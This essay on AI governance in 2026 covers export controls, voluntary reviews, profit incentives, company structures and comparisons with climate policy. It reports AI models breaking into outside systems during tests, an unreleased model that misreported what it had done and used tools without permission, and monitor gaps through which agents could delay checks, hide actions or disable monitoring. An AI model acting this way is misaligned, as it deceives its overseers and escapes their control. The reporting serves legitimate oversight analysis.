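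Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the published letter and reached a more doubtful conclusion. Commerce had cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia and China, but its order covered all foreigners. The law restricts the release of technology to foreigners, but a customer who queries the model never receives its weights or code. Commerce has traditionally treated similar cloud services as outside these controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not clearly cover it.

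In Commerce's defense, Congress has allowed interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A foreign developer can also learn a good deal from a model without seeing its weights, by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned about this.

The dispute ended with a negotiated settlement. On June 26 the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos again, and on June 30 Commerce dropped the licence requirement for both models, according to the wording quoted by Miller. DW reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them. A customer had sued on June 23, arguing that the order went beyond what the law allowed.

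Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the settlement. The company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops harmless requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic tested eight other models, including small and old ones, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If those tests are right, the restriction deprived ordinary users of a great deal while keeping very little from attackers.

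Under Anthropic's proposed limits on regulators, an agency could not act on its own judgment of the risk, so it could not have restricted Fable because of the Amazon report alone. An independent evaluator, or Anthropic itself, would first have had to conclude that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe. This requirement would have prevented an 18-day shutdown over a minor flaw. But if the flaw had been as serious as Sacks believed, officials who knew about it would have had to wait for the evaluator or Anthropic to agree before restricting the model.

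### Soft nationalisation, out of order

The Cairo Review predicted that the American government would extend its control in stages, starting with reports and evaluations and later requiring its consent to certain deployments. In 2026 officials partly reversed this order. They took Fable off the market in June and limited who could use GPT-5.6 at launch, while their framework for routine evaluations was not ready until August.

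Some elements of a later stage, in which companies become closely involved in the state's work, have also appeared. According to Chatham House, a June 5 directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Officials have also discussed equity stakes. But the government has not given itself priority in using the companies' chips, and developers still decide what to train.

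A government can exert extensive control over a company without owning it, as the US government does with defence contractors. Bostrom lists the tools it uses on companies such as Lockheed Martin, which include security clearances, officials stationed in factories and orders that the company must put ahead of other customers' work. The government also has a great deal of bargaining power because it is their main customer. AI companies sell to hundreds of millions of people, so losing a government contract would hurt them less than it would hurt Lockheed, and less than losing permission to sell their best product.

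Companies can also gain some control over the agencies that test their models. Anthropic has offered to supply engineers and computing power for the government's tests of its models. This would help an agency that is short of both, but the agency might then hesitate to anger a company it depends on to run its tests.

### What voluntary rules leave out

The main objection to the American arrangement is that a country cannot regulate so important a technology with "secret, voluntary rules", as Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote in a post that Forlini quoted. People outside the process cannot see what the government asks for or insist that a company provide it.

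Defenders can reply that voluntary arrangements are quick. Before the framework was complete, the government had worked with OpenAI ahead of GPT-5.6's broader launch on July 9, and Google had given the government early access to a cyber model later that month. New legislation would have taken far longer. Officials can also learn from an early agreement what a good law should contain.

The need for speed is a good reason to start without a law, since only Congress could have made the review compulsory. But it doesn't justify secrecy, because officials had a finished framework in August and could have published it immediately. They may be right to keep the test secret, because a developer who knew the threshold could build a model that stayed just under it. But disclosing how long a review lasts or how a company can challenge its result seems unlikely to help attackers.

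The lack of enforceable rules hurts both the public and the companies. A developer can decline the review, and the order gives nobody a right to sue over it. But officials might still use export law, which they applied to Fable, against a company that declines. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University quoted by 高, called the result a system of soft compliance, in which companies cannot really refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said it would accept a government power to block unsafe models if a statute made the process transparent and fair. Axios observed that it was still unclear what evidence should trigger intervention, or how the public would know that the intervention was justified.

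Compulsory reviews would also have gaps if they applied only before release. Chatham House points out that such reviews do not slow development. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing, when no release decision was involved. OpenAI's blueprint tries to address this by having outside assessors examine models that a company uses internally.

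Voluntary cooperation could work better when a company makes a dangerous discovery. Suppose a company testing an unreleased model found a mathematical weakness in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It could tell its government first and withhold the method, which would give organisations time to switch to newer standards.

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's June plan would clearly require such a warning. Anthropic's definition of a critical safety incident, for example, covers stolen weights and harm that has already happened, but not a dangerous discovery. Secrecy would also be easy to justify, since publishing the method could help attackers.

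The company could still choose not to give the warning, and a less scrupulous developer might keep such a discovery secret or sell it. The confidential reporting that Winter and Bullock recommend could remove that choice without making the details public, if the law covered dangerous discoveries as well as accidents. But an American reporting law would not ensure that other countries were warned, because the US government would have no obligation to share what it learned.

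## Whether profit pushes AI companies to take too much risk

Most schemes for dividing authority between companies and governments let the company decide how much to spend on safety. A company that answers to investors may spend less than the public would want, because it bears only part of the damage from an accident.

### A safeguard worth ten times its price

Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and removes a 0.1 percent chance of an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage. The safeguard prevents an expected loss of $1 billion, ten times its price. But a developer worth $50 billion can lose no more than that in the accident, so its own expected loss is 0.1 percent of $50 billion, or $50 million. If it considers only its shareholders, it will decline the safeguard, which saves them a net $50 million on average and leaves everyone else with an expected loss of $950 million.

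Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. A charity with $50 billion that cared only about its own survival would make the same choice, so the problem isn't strictly about profit. But the people who run a charity are supposed to care about everyone it affects, while investors expect a company's managers to put returns first.

The developer breaks even when 0.1 percent of its value equals the price of the safeguard, which happens at $100 billion.

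| Developer's value | Most it can lose | What the safeguard is worth to it | Does it pay $100 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 million | No |
| $100 billion | $100 billion | $100 million | Indifferent |
| $852 billion (OpenAI in March 2026) | $852 billion | $852 million | Yes |
| $2 trillion (about what Anthropic sought) | $1 trillion | $1 billion | Yes |

The biggest developers are well past the break-even point, so on these numbers their shareholders' interests mostly match the public's. Smaller developers are not well past that point, and some of them publish their models' weights.

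A company's size helps less if the disaster is bigger too. Suppose a better safeguard costs $5 billion and removes a 0.1 percent chance of $100 trillion in damage, a little less than the world produces in a year. The safeguard is worth $100 billion to society but only $2 billion to a $2 trillion company, which can lose no more than its own value, so the company doesn't pay for it.

Caution can also cost a company more as it grows. If the safeguard is a delay that lowers any developer's value by 0.2 percent, the $50 billion firm loses $100 million and the $2 trillion firm loses $4 billion. Much of that $4 billion would go to rivals, so society would lose less than the firm, but the firm has no reason to count its rivals' gains.

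### Liability, insurance and reputation

All of this assumes that the developer would lose everything it has in an accident. If no court made it pay and no customers left, the safeguard would be worth nothing to a developer of any size. Liability law can make the developer pay, but only as far as victims can prove their case. If victims had an even chance of winning, the break-even value in the first example would double to $200 billion.

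Compulsory insurance can give a firm a reason to be careful even if it is too small to pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose the law requires the $50 billion firm to carry $250 billion of cover. The safeguard lowers the insurer's expected payout by $250 million, so the insurer can cut the premium by more than $100 million if the firm installs it. The insurer must be able to pay out $250 billion and to tell whether the safeguard works. If the premium is the same with or without the safeguard, the firm has less reason to be careful than it would have without insurance.

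Reputational damage can't add to the firm's loss from the trillion-dollar accident, which already wipes out the firm, but it can add to the loss from smaller accidents. If the same safeguard also removes a 1 percent chance of a scandal that would drive away $10 billion of business, it is worth another $100 million to the $50 billion firm, which is enough for the firm to buy it. Concern for reputation does less to prevent harm to people who aren't customers, as the history of fossil-fuel companies suggests.

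A defender of the companies could point out that they also ignore benefits to other people. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 percent of the value of their inventions. If a developer delays a model useful for medical research, patients may lose much more than the developer loses in sales. So profit could in principle make a company too slow to release a safe and useful model, as well as too quick to release a dangerous one. Which error is more likely depends on the model, and the argument about excessive risk is strongest for models that could cause a catastrophe.

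### Lawsuits so far

Courts can already make developers pay for harm to identifiable people. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That was less than 1 percent of the company's $183 billion valuation at the time.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued it in June. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

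OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. In one of the first, filed in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, alleged that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into a week to launch before a Google product. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. If the allegation about testing is true, it is a direct example of a company putting sales ahead of safety.

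The companies can afford the sums involved in these cases, so the cases are weak evidence of how liability would work after a disaster that bankrupted the developer.

### OpenAI after nonprofit control

A company can also try to change whose interests its managers serve. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research organisation and later created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit board's control. Microsoft invested billions but, as Silicon UK reported, had no direct say in how the company was governed.

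OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of whom expected to sell shares soon, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days. Fortune (2024) reported that three directors focused on AGI safety lost their seats. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had since left the company, told the magazine about a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about AGI's risks, and said the company's lobbying and communications teams had gained influence.

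The dispute over Altman's firing shows that a board's legal control has little force when the staff can take the company's work elsewhere. It does not show investors overturning a safety decision, because the board had not said that it fired him over safety. About half of the safety researchers had left by August 2024, according to Fortune (2024), and Jan Leike, who had led some of their work, complained that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products".

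In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, took about 26 percent of the shares and kept the power to appoint and replace the company's directors. Before allowing the change, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained written commitments that the directors must consider only the company's mission on safety questions, not shareholders' returns, and that a safety committee of the Foundation can halt a release.

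On paper, the Foundation can overrule investors on safety, and two public officials can hold the company to that promise. But when the structure took effect, the Foundation and the company had nearly the same board members. The Foundation also has the same conflict of interest as a government shareholder. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation, a delay that cut the share price by 10 percent would leave the Foundation with over $20 billion less to give to good causes.

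### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, commits its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI".

Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue directors for neglecting this duty, so a bystander harmed by the company could not. Courts also give the directors wide discretion. The status therefore protects directors who choose to spend money on safety but does little to make them do so. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the status might lead some investors to value the shares less. Any such effect did not stop the shares from closing at $88.91 on November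 20, above their offer price of $83, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

The company's more unusual safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. They hold a special class of share that pays nothing but lets them elect directors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained that the trustees would at first elect one of the five directors and gradually gain the power to elect a majority.

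The right to fill most seats doesn't guarantee a majority of votes. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that shortly before the share sale, the trust could fill four of seven seats but had left one empty. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

The share sale also gave a company owned by the seven co-founders a single share carrying 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. The other shareholders can't outvote the founders on these matters, even if they all vote together. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the aim was to protect the founders from pressure by outside shareholders.

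Who can overrule the trust is less clear. loops found nothing in the pre-sale charter that would let shareholders overrule it, but noted that the trust's own agreement is not public. In 2023 Anthropic described "failsafe" terms under which very large majorities of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the new filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

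If that reading is right, the structure protects Anthropic's safety decisions much better from outside investors than from its founders and staff, who also own shares. The founders may care less about the share price than most owners would. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that they had all pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth.

Investors and suppliers also have influence that doesn't depend on votes. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The company had $131 billion before the sale and, by Zinner's account, expected to net about $117 billion from it. It will have to earn or borrow most of the rest, even if trustees use their power to replace directors. Some of the potential lenders are also suppliers and shareholders. Google bought about $10 billion of shares and could provide another $10 billion in financing if conditions are met.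 Broadcom supplies equipment and has offered to help pay for it.

### What companies changed in their safety frameworks

A safety framework lists the dangerous abilities a developer will test for and the precautions the developer will take if a model has them. No law required the first frameworks, so companies could rewrite them when they became inconvenient.

In its original framework, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on the risks of its models and a published list of safety goals.

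When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it stopped treating persuasion as a danger that could hold up a release. It also added a clause that lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

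In September 2026 OpenAI added a commitment to investigate and disclose cases in which its models act against its intentions. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out the process and came with six reports on the previous six months. A month earlier, OpenAI had dissolved the team responsible for monitoring catastrophic risks and given its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). That could weaken the work or spread it more widely, and the reorganisation alone isn't enough evidence to tell which.

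The companies weakened their expensive promises, since pausing or holding back a model can cost billions, and added ones that mostly require staff time and some embarrassment. This is roughly what one would expect if profit shaped the revisions. The companies' own explanation is that none of them can safely slow down alone. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a commitment to host outside evaluators but to slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry does too.

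Both explanations may be true. A company that would gladly pause if everyone else did will still, in practice, keep going.

### Scores for keeping promises

In 2023 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on these commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, but the average was a little over 50 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

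The study counted only what companies had disclosed, so a company with strong security that it hadn't described publicly would score badly. The security scores therefore probably make companies' practices look worse than they are. Outsiders can't tell by how much, which is a problem for anyone asked to rely on a voluntary promise.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade developers on safety. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, got a D or slightly worse. No company scored above a D on its plans to prevent existential catastrophe.

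An organisation with different politics might have given higher grades, but the grader's politics less easily explain the differences between companies. All eight face commercial pressure, so profit can't explain the gap between a C+ and a D. The people in charge, and perhaps the structures they have chosen, seem to matter too.

### Inside OpenAI's monitoring

Outsiders can learn little about what happens inside a company from its published promises. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, OpenAI let one researcher from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, work inside the company to study how it monitors its internal AI agents. OpenAI uses an AI model to review what the agents do and flag suspicious behaviour for people to check.

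*Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the researchers could read internal code and the monitor's instructions, and interviewed about a dozen staff. They estimated that 75 to 94 percent of activity by agents using the strongest models was eligible for monitoring. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the figure was 99.2 percent. At the start of the review, the monitor did not cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward.

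The monitor did not cover all eligible activity. It skipped the step in which an agent condensed its memory to make room for more work, and METR estimated that this left about 10 percent of eligible Codex activity unmonitored from May to July. During that period, the monitor also ran only when an agent handed control back to its user, so an agent could have delayed the check indefinitely by continuing to work. The researchers could not establish whether any agent had done so.

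They also found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their recent actions. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that two settings could switch off monitoring for new agents, and that Codex agents could in principle get around their restrictions and do anything the person running them could do.

OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR has not checked this. In October the company wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors all reinforcement learning runs of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its leading model that summer.

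These gaps don't by themselves show that profit was to blame. OpenAI's staff had noticed the memory problem before the outside researchers arrived, and they fixed it during the review. Public agencies also leave holes in their computer security. On the other hand, OpenAI was running powerful agents every day with a monitor that had not kept up with them, and slowing the agents down until it did would have meant getting less work done. OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting the researchers in when no law required it to, although it removed details of the most serious flaw from the published report.

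### The dismissed researchers

Two weeks before METR published those findings, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

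The three researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. He said that talking to METR was part of his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping it possible to monitor AI systems, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

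Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI has not described what the three disclosed. Both accounts could be partly right, since an employee might break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know. Whether the company should fire that employee depends on what the rule was protecting.

The dispute matters beyond these three jobs because outside evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. The researchers said they feared that how OpenAI communicated about the firings had discouraged others from disagreeing openly. The legal protection that Winter and Bullock want for employees who warn the government could also cover those who speak to approved evaluators, while still letting companies punish staff who leak secrets to competitors.

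### Models that companies held back

Companies sometimes give up revenue for safety. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been only days or weeks from launch, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, and OpenAI was losing billions of dollars that quarter.

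In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reports that OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. Jain said it also went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

This is evidence against the idea that a company will release anything it can sell. But paying customers would also notice these faults. A business doesn't want an agent that misreports its work, so concern for reputation could have led to the same decision. OpenAI also expected its later models to be more capable, so it gave up some months of sales at most.

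Some of Anthropic's choices are harder to explain as responses to customer complaints. Time reported in 2024 that the company had a version of its Claude chatbot ready in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and took most of the market, so the decision may have cost Anthropic billions of dollars. In early 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, although the refusal also won it admirers.

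Anthropic's restriction of Mythos in spring 2026 is closest to the safeguard example, because a model skilled at cyberattacks mostly endangers people who are strangers to the company. Anthropic gave up general sales of its strongest model and supplied it only to selected organisations. By then the company was also far above the $100 billion break-even point and had a great deal to lose if somebody used Mythos to shut down a hospital network.

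## Whether democracies can act in time, and what climate policy shows

If companies spend too little on safety, governments have a reason to step in, but intervention helps only if it comes in time. People who doubt that it will usually cite climate change. Scientists have warned about it for decades and almost every country has promised to act, but the world still emits about as much greenhouse gas as it ever has.

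### Why elected governments act late

Timing is part of the explanation. If a government closes a coal-fired power station this year, the workers lose their jobs before the next election, while the floods that the closure helps to prevent might not have come for decades. MacKenzie (2013), in *Future Publics*, lists four standard reasons for doubting that democracies can handle long-term problems: short electoral cycles, voters' immediate concerns, powerful groups with short-term interests, and the fact that future people cannot vote.

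Powerful groups have the most influence when a policy spreads its benefits thinly and concentrates its costs, as the economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965. Suppose a rule would save each of 100 million households $20 a year and cost ten companies $100 million a year each. The country would gain a net $1 billion a year. But few people would write to their representative over $20, while a company could spend tens of millions on lobbyists and still come out ahead if it stopped the rule.

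Countries can also free-ride on each other. Suppose a country spends $10 billion on cutting its emissions and prevents $50 billion of damage around the world, but only $1 billion of that damage would have happened at home. The world as a whole gains $40 billion and the country loses $9 billion, so every country would prefer that the others cut their emissions. Dictatorships have the same incentive. China emits more than any other country, and competitive elections can't be the reason because it doesn't hold them.

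### What voters reward

There is good evidence that voters undervalue prevention. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with votes in nearly all of the 3,141 US counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. They then tested whether the president's party did better in a county when more money had gone there in the three years before the election, adjusting for national swings, the county's usual vote and disaster damage.

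Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief spending, but they detected no reward for preparedness spending. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the party about 0.8 percentage points there, and they estimated that each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief.

Federal spending showed the same pattern as the votes. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. In the years before the 1988 election it spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. In the years before the 2004 election it spent one cent, or five cents if fire department grants, which were mostly about terrorism, are included.

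This was probably a bad bargain for the country. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle, and about $15 in total after allowing for interest and for defences wearing out. The $7 figure is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95 percent range of roughly $1.60 to $13, but even the low end exceeds the dollar spent. It is also an average for projects that the government chose to fund, and the best project it turned down might have saved less.

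The study's results suggest that prevention is unpopular largely because no particular voter can tell that they have benefited. This explanation fits the results better than the one suggested by the word "myopic" in the study's title, that voters ignore the future. Voters did not reward preparedness even when the government started and finished a project within one presidential term. Nor did they reward relief that went to whole communities, such as debris removal. They responded only to money paid directly to recipients such as households and farmers. The results don't rule out short-sightedness, because the benefits of a flood wall come later however quickly a government builds it.

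An official who prevented an AI-assisted attack on a hospital would have the same difficulty. No patient would know that they had been saved.

### Governments that did invest

Elected governments sometimes accept costs now for benefits much later. In *Governing for the long term*, Jacobs (2011) studied when this happens, mainly through the history of public pensions in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany. He argues that such a policy has to overcome voters' scarce attention, the difficulty of predicting its effects, and interest groups that would rather shift the cost to others.

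One of Jacobs's cases is Canada's 1998 pension reform. The government's chief actuary warned in 1995 that the national pension fund would be empty by 2015. Federal and provincial governments then agreed to raise contributions from about 6 percent of covered earnings to 9.9 percent by 2003 and to invest the extra money. Workers and employers began paying more right away to support pensions decades in the future, and the governing party still won the next election. By 2025 the fund held more than C$700 billion.

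Canada had an official forecast that gave a date, and governments of different parties shared the blame for raising pension contributions. The United States waited longer to repair its own system, until 1983, when the main pension fund was months away from being unable to pay full benefits on time.

These examples suggest that democracies can prepare for a slow problem if they agree on when it will arrive, but AI policymakers have no forecast as reliable as the actuary's.

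### The climate record

In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded that the world can no longer avoid passing 1.5°C of warming, the more ambitious limit in the 2015 Paris Agreement. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), warming on the best path still available would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C and then fall. Countries would have to cut emissions by 45 percent between 2025 and 2035, but their current pledges would cut them by only 11 to 15 percent. *Five Facts You Need To Know* (Shah, 2026) quotes Anne Olhoff, one of the report's authors, as saying, "We've spent decades postponing cuts to emissions."

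The emissions gap is UNEP's term for the difference between the emissions countries have promised and the emissions a temperature goal allows. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints UNEP's summary, puts the 2035 gap at 16 billion tonnes for the path back to 1.5°C and 6 billion tonnes for staying below 2°C. The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their yearly emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries raised theirs by 7.2 billion.

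Projections for this century have nevertheless improved a good deal since 2015. The table combines figures from the think tank IISD's summary of UNEP's 2025 report and from Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026), which covers the new UNEP report.

| Projected warming by 2100 | At the time of the Paris Agreement | UNEP, 2025 | UNEP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under current policies | Just below 4°C | 2.8°C | 2.8°C |
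| If countries keep their pledges | 3–3.5°C | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.6°C |

UNEP considers the fall significant, although its methods have changed over the decade and the columns are not strictly comparable. Most of the improvement is not recent. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C of warming under current policies and describes collective action as essentially stalled for five years.

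Cheaper solar panels account for part of the improvement, but German subsidies and Chinese industrial policy helped lower their price. Some countries have done much better than average. Britain emits about half as much as it did in 1990, though some of its manufacturing has moved abroad. Since 2008, its law has set binding emissions limits for five years at a time.

Democracies responded to climate change late and too weakly, but their response is still useful because the damage builds up gradually and each tenth of a degree of warming avoided reduces it. A late response would be much less useful against an AI system that did most of its damage in a week.

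### What Exxon knew

Oil companies' record suggests that leaving climate policy to private firms would have been worse. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared forecasts that ExxonMobil's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed. Between 63 and 83 percent of the forecasts were accurate. They averaged 0.2°C of warming per decade, about the same as independent scientists' forecasts.

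In a conference summary of the study, Rahmstorf and colleagues added that Exxon's scientists had correctly rejected the idea of a coming ice age and predicted when human-caused warming would first be detectable. But Supran says in a press release from the Potsdam climate institute (PIK), *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew*, that the company publicly exaggerated the uncertainties, criticised climate models and feigned ignorance about when warming would become measurable.

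Exxon also belonged to the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that campaigned against the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. The sociologist Robert Brulle estimated in 2018 that organisations had spent more than $2 billion lobbying Congress on climate change between 2000 and 2016. The industries that produce or burn fossil fuels outspent environmental groups and renewable-energy companies by about ten to one.

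It is hard to say how much of the delay this explains. Governments had their own scientists, and James Hansen of NASA told a Senate committee in 1988 that global warming had begun. Congress did not pass a major climate law until 2022, and it cut back many of that law's tax credits three years later. Voters also resist climate policies even without Exxon's influence. In 2025 Canada scrapped its carbon charge on consumers, although it had returned most of the money to households as rebates.

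Still, private companies worked hard to bring about the delay, so not all of it should count as a failure of government. The case also weakens Leung's argument from expertise, because Exxon understood the danger about as well as anyone and used its influence to slow the response.

### Two cases of faster action

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985, and 28 months later two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol. Every member of the UN eventually joined. The treaty has cut use of the chemicals it covers by about 99 percent, and scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to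 its 1980 level by about 2040.

The ozone problem was easier to solve than climate change in several ways. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont made about a quarter. DuPont fought regulation for years but began supporting international limits in 1986, when it saw a market for substitutes. American officials also estimated that the benefits to the United States, mostly from preventing skin cancer, would far exceed the costs, so the country had little reason to free-ride. The treaty discouraged other countries from free-riding by restricting trade with those that stayed out.

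The first version of the Montreal Protocol only required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs. Governments tightened it repeatedly as the science and the substitutes improved, and in 1990 they set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. If negotiators had waited for agreement on a complete ban, the cuts would have started later.

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines, was faster still. The Trump administration launched it in May 2020, and the Food and Drug Administration authorised the first vaccine less than seven months later. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years. The government ordered hundreds of millions of doses in advance and paid some companies to start manufacturing before their trials had finished, so taxpayers would bear much of the loss if a vaccine failed. Private companies did most of the development.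 Pfizer declined federal research money but accepted a government order worth nearly $2 billion.

Operation Warp Speed shows how fast a democracy can move with enough money and a frightened public. But it began when Covid-19 was already killing thousands of people, and nearly 300,000 Americans had died by the time regulators authorised the first vaccine. It also paid companies to do something they wanted to do anyway, whereas a government that wants to delay a profitable AI model has to ask a company to act against its commercial interests.

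### How AI compares with climate

| | Climate | AI | Government action on AI is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Damage builds over decades | Abilities grow within months | Harder |
| Number of actors | Billions of emitters in every country | A few frontier developers and chip makers | Easier |
| Visibility of harm | Gradual, with worsening disasters | Plain for everyday harms, perhaps sudden for catastrophes | Easier for everyday harms, harder for catastrophes |
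| Scientific agreement | Near-unanimous on the cause | Experts disagree about timing and danger | Harder |
| Lobbying | Heavy and mostly against action | Heavy, but companies disagree | Harder, though less so than for climate |

Rapid AI progress mostly makes regulation harder, because a rule can be out of date before it applies. But it also removes one of the usual excuses for delay, because if transformative AI arrives within a few years, a politician who prepares for it may still be in office to see the benefits, which almost never happens with climate policy.

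The biggest advantage AI regulation has over climate policy is the small number of companies involved. A climate policy has to change how people heat their homes, travel and farm, whereas an AI rule could cover most frontier development by binding fewer than ten firms. Those firms rely on advanced chips, nearly all of which are made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. This concentration makes AI look more like the ozone problem, except that CFCs had substitutes that did the same job and nobody sells a harmless substitute for a frontier model. The advantage could also be temporary, because lower-cost developers are only months behind and some of them publish their models' weights.

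Free-riding may be less of a problem too. The country in the earlier example kept only 2 percent of the benefit of its emissions cuts. Suppose the United States spends $10 billion to prevent an AI disaster that would do an expected $50 billion of damage worldwide. If damage were roughly proportional to the size of each economy, about a quarter of it, or $12.5 billion, would be American, so the spending would be worthwhile even if no other country helped. The argument holds only if the danger comes from American developers, since American safety rules would do little about a reckless company elsewhere.

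Everyday harms from AI are easier to see than a change in the average temperature. Parents who blame a chatbot for their child's death can testify to a legislature, and people notice when their electricity bill goes up. Catastrophic harms may come with less warning. The break-ins to outside systems by models during tests in 2026 were some warning, but they did little lasting damage, so governments could easily treat them as ordinary security failures.

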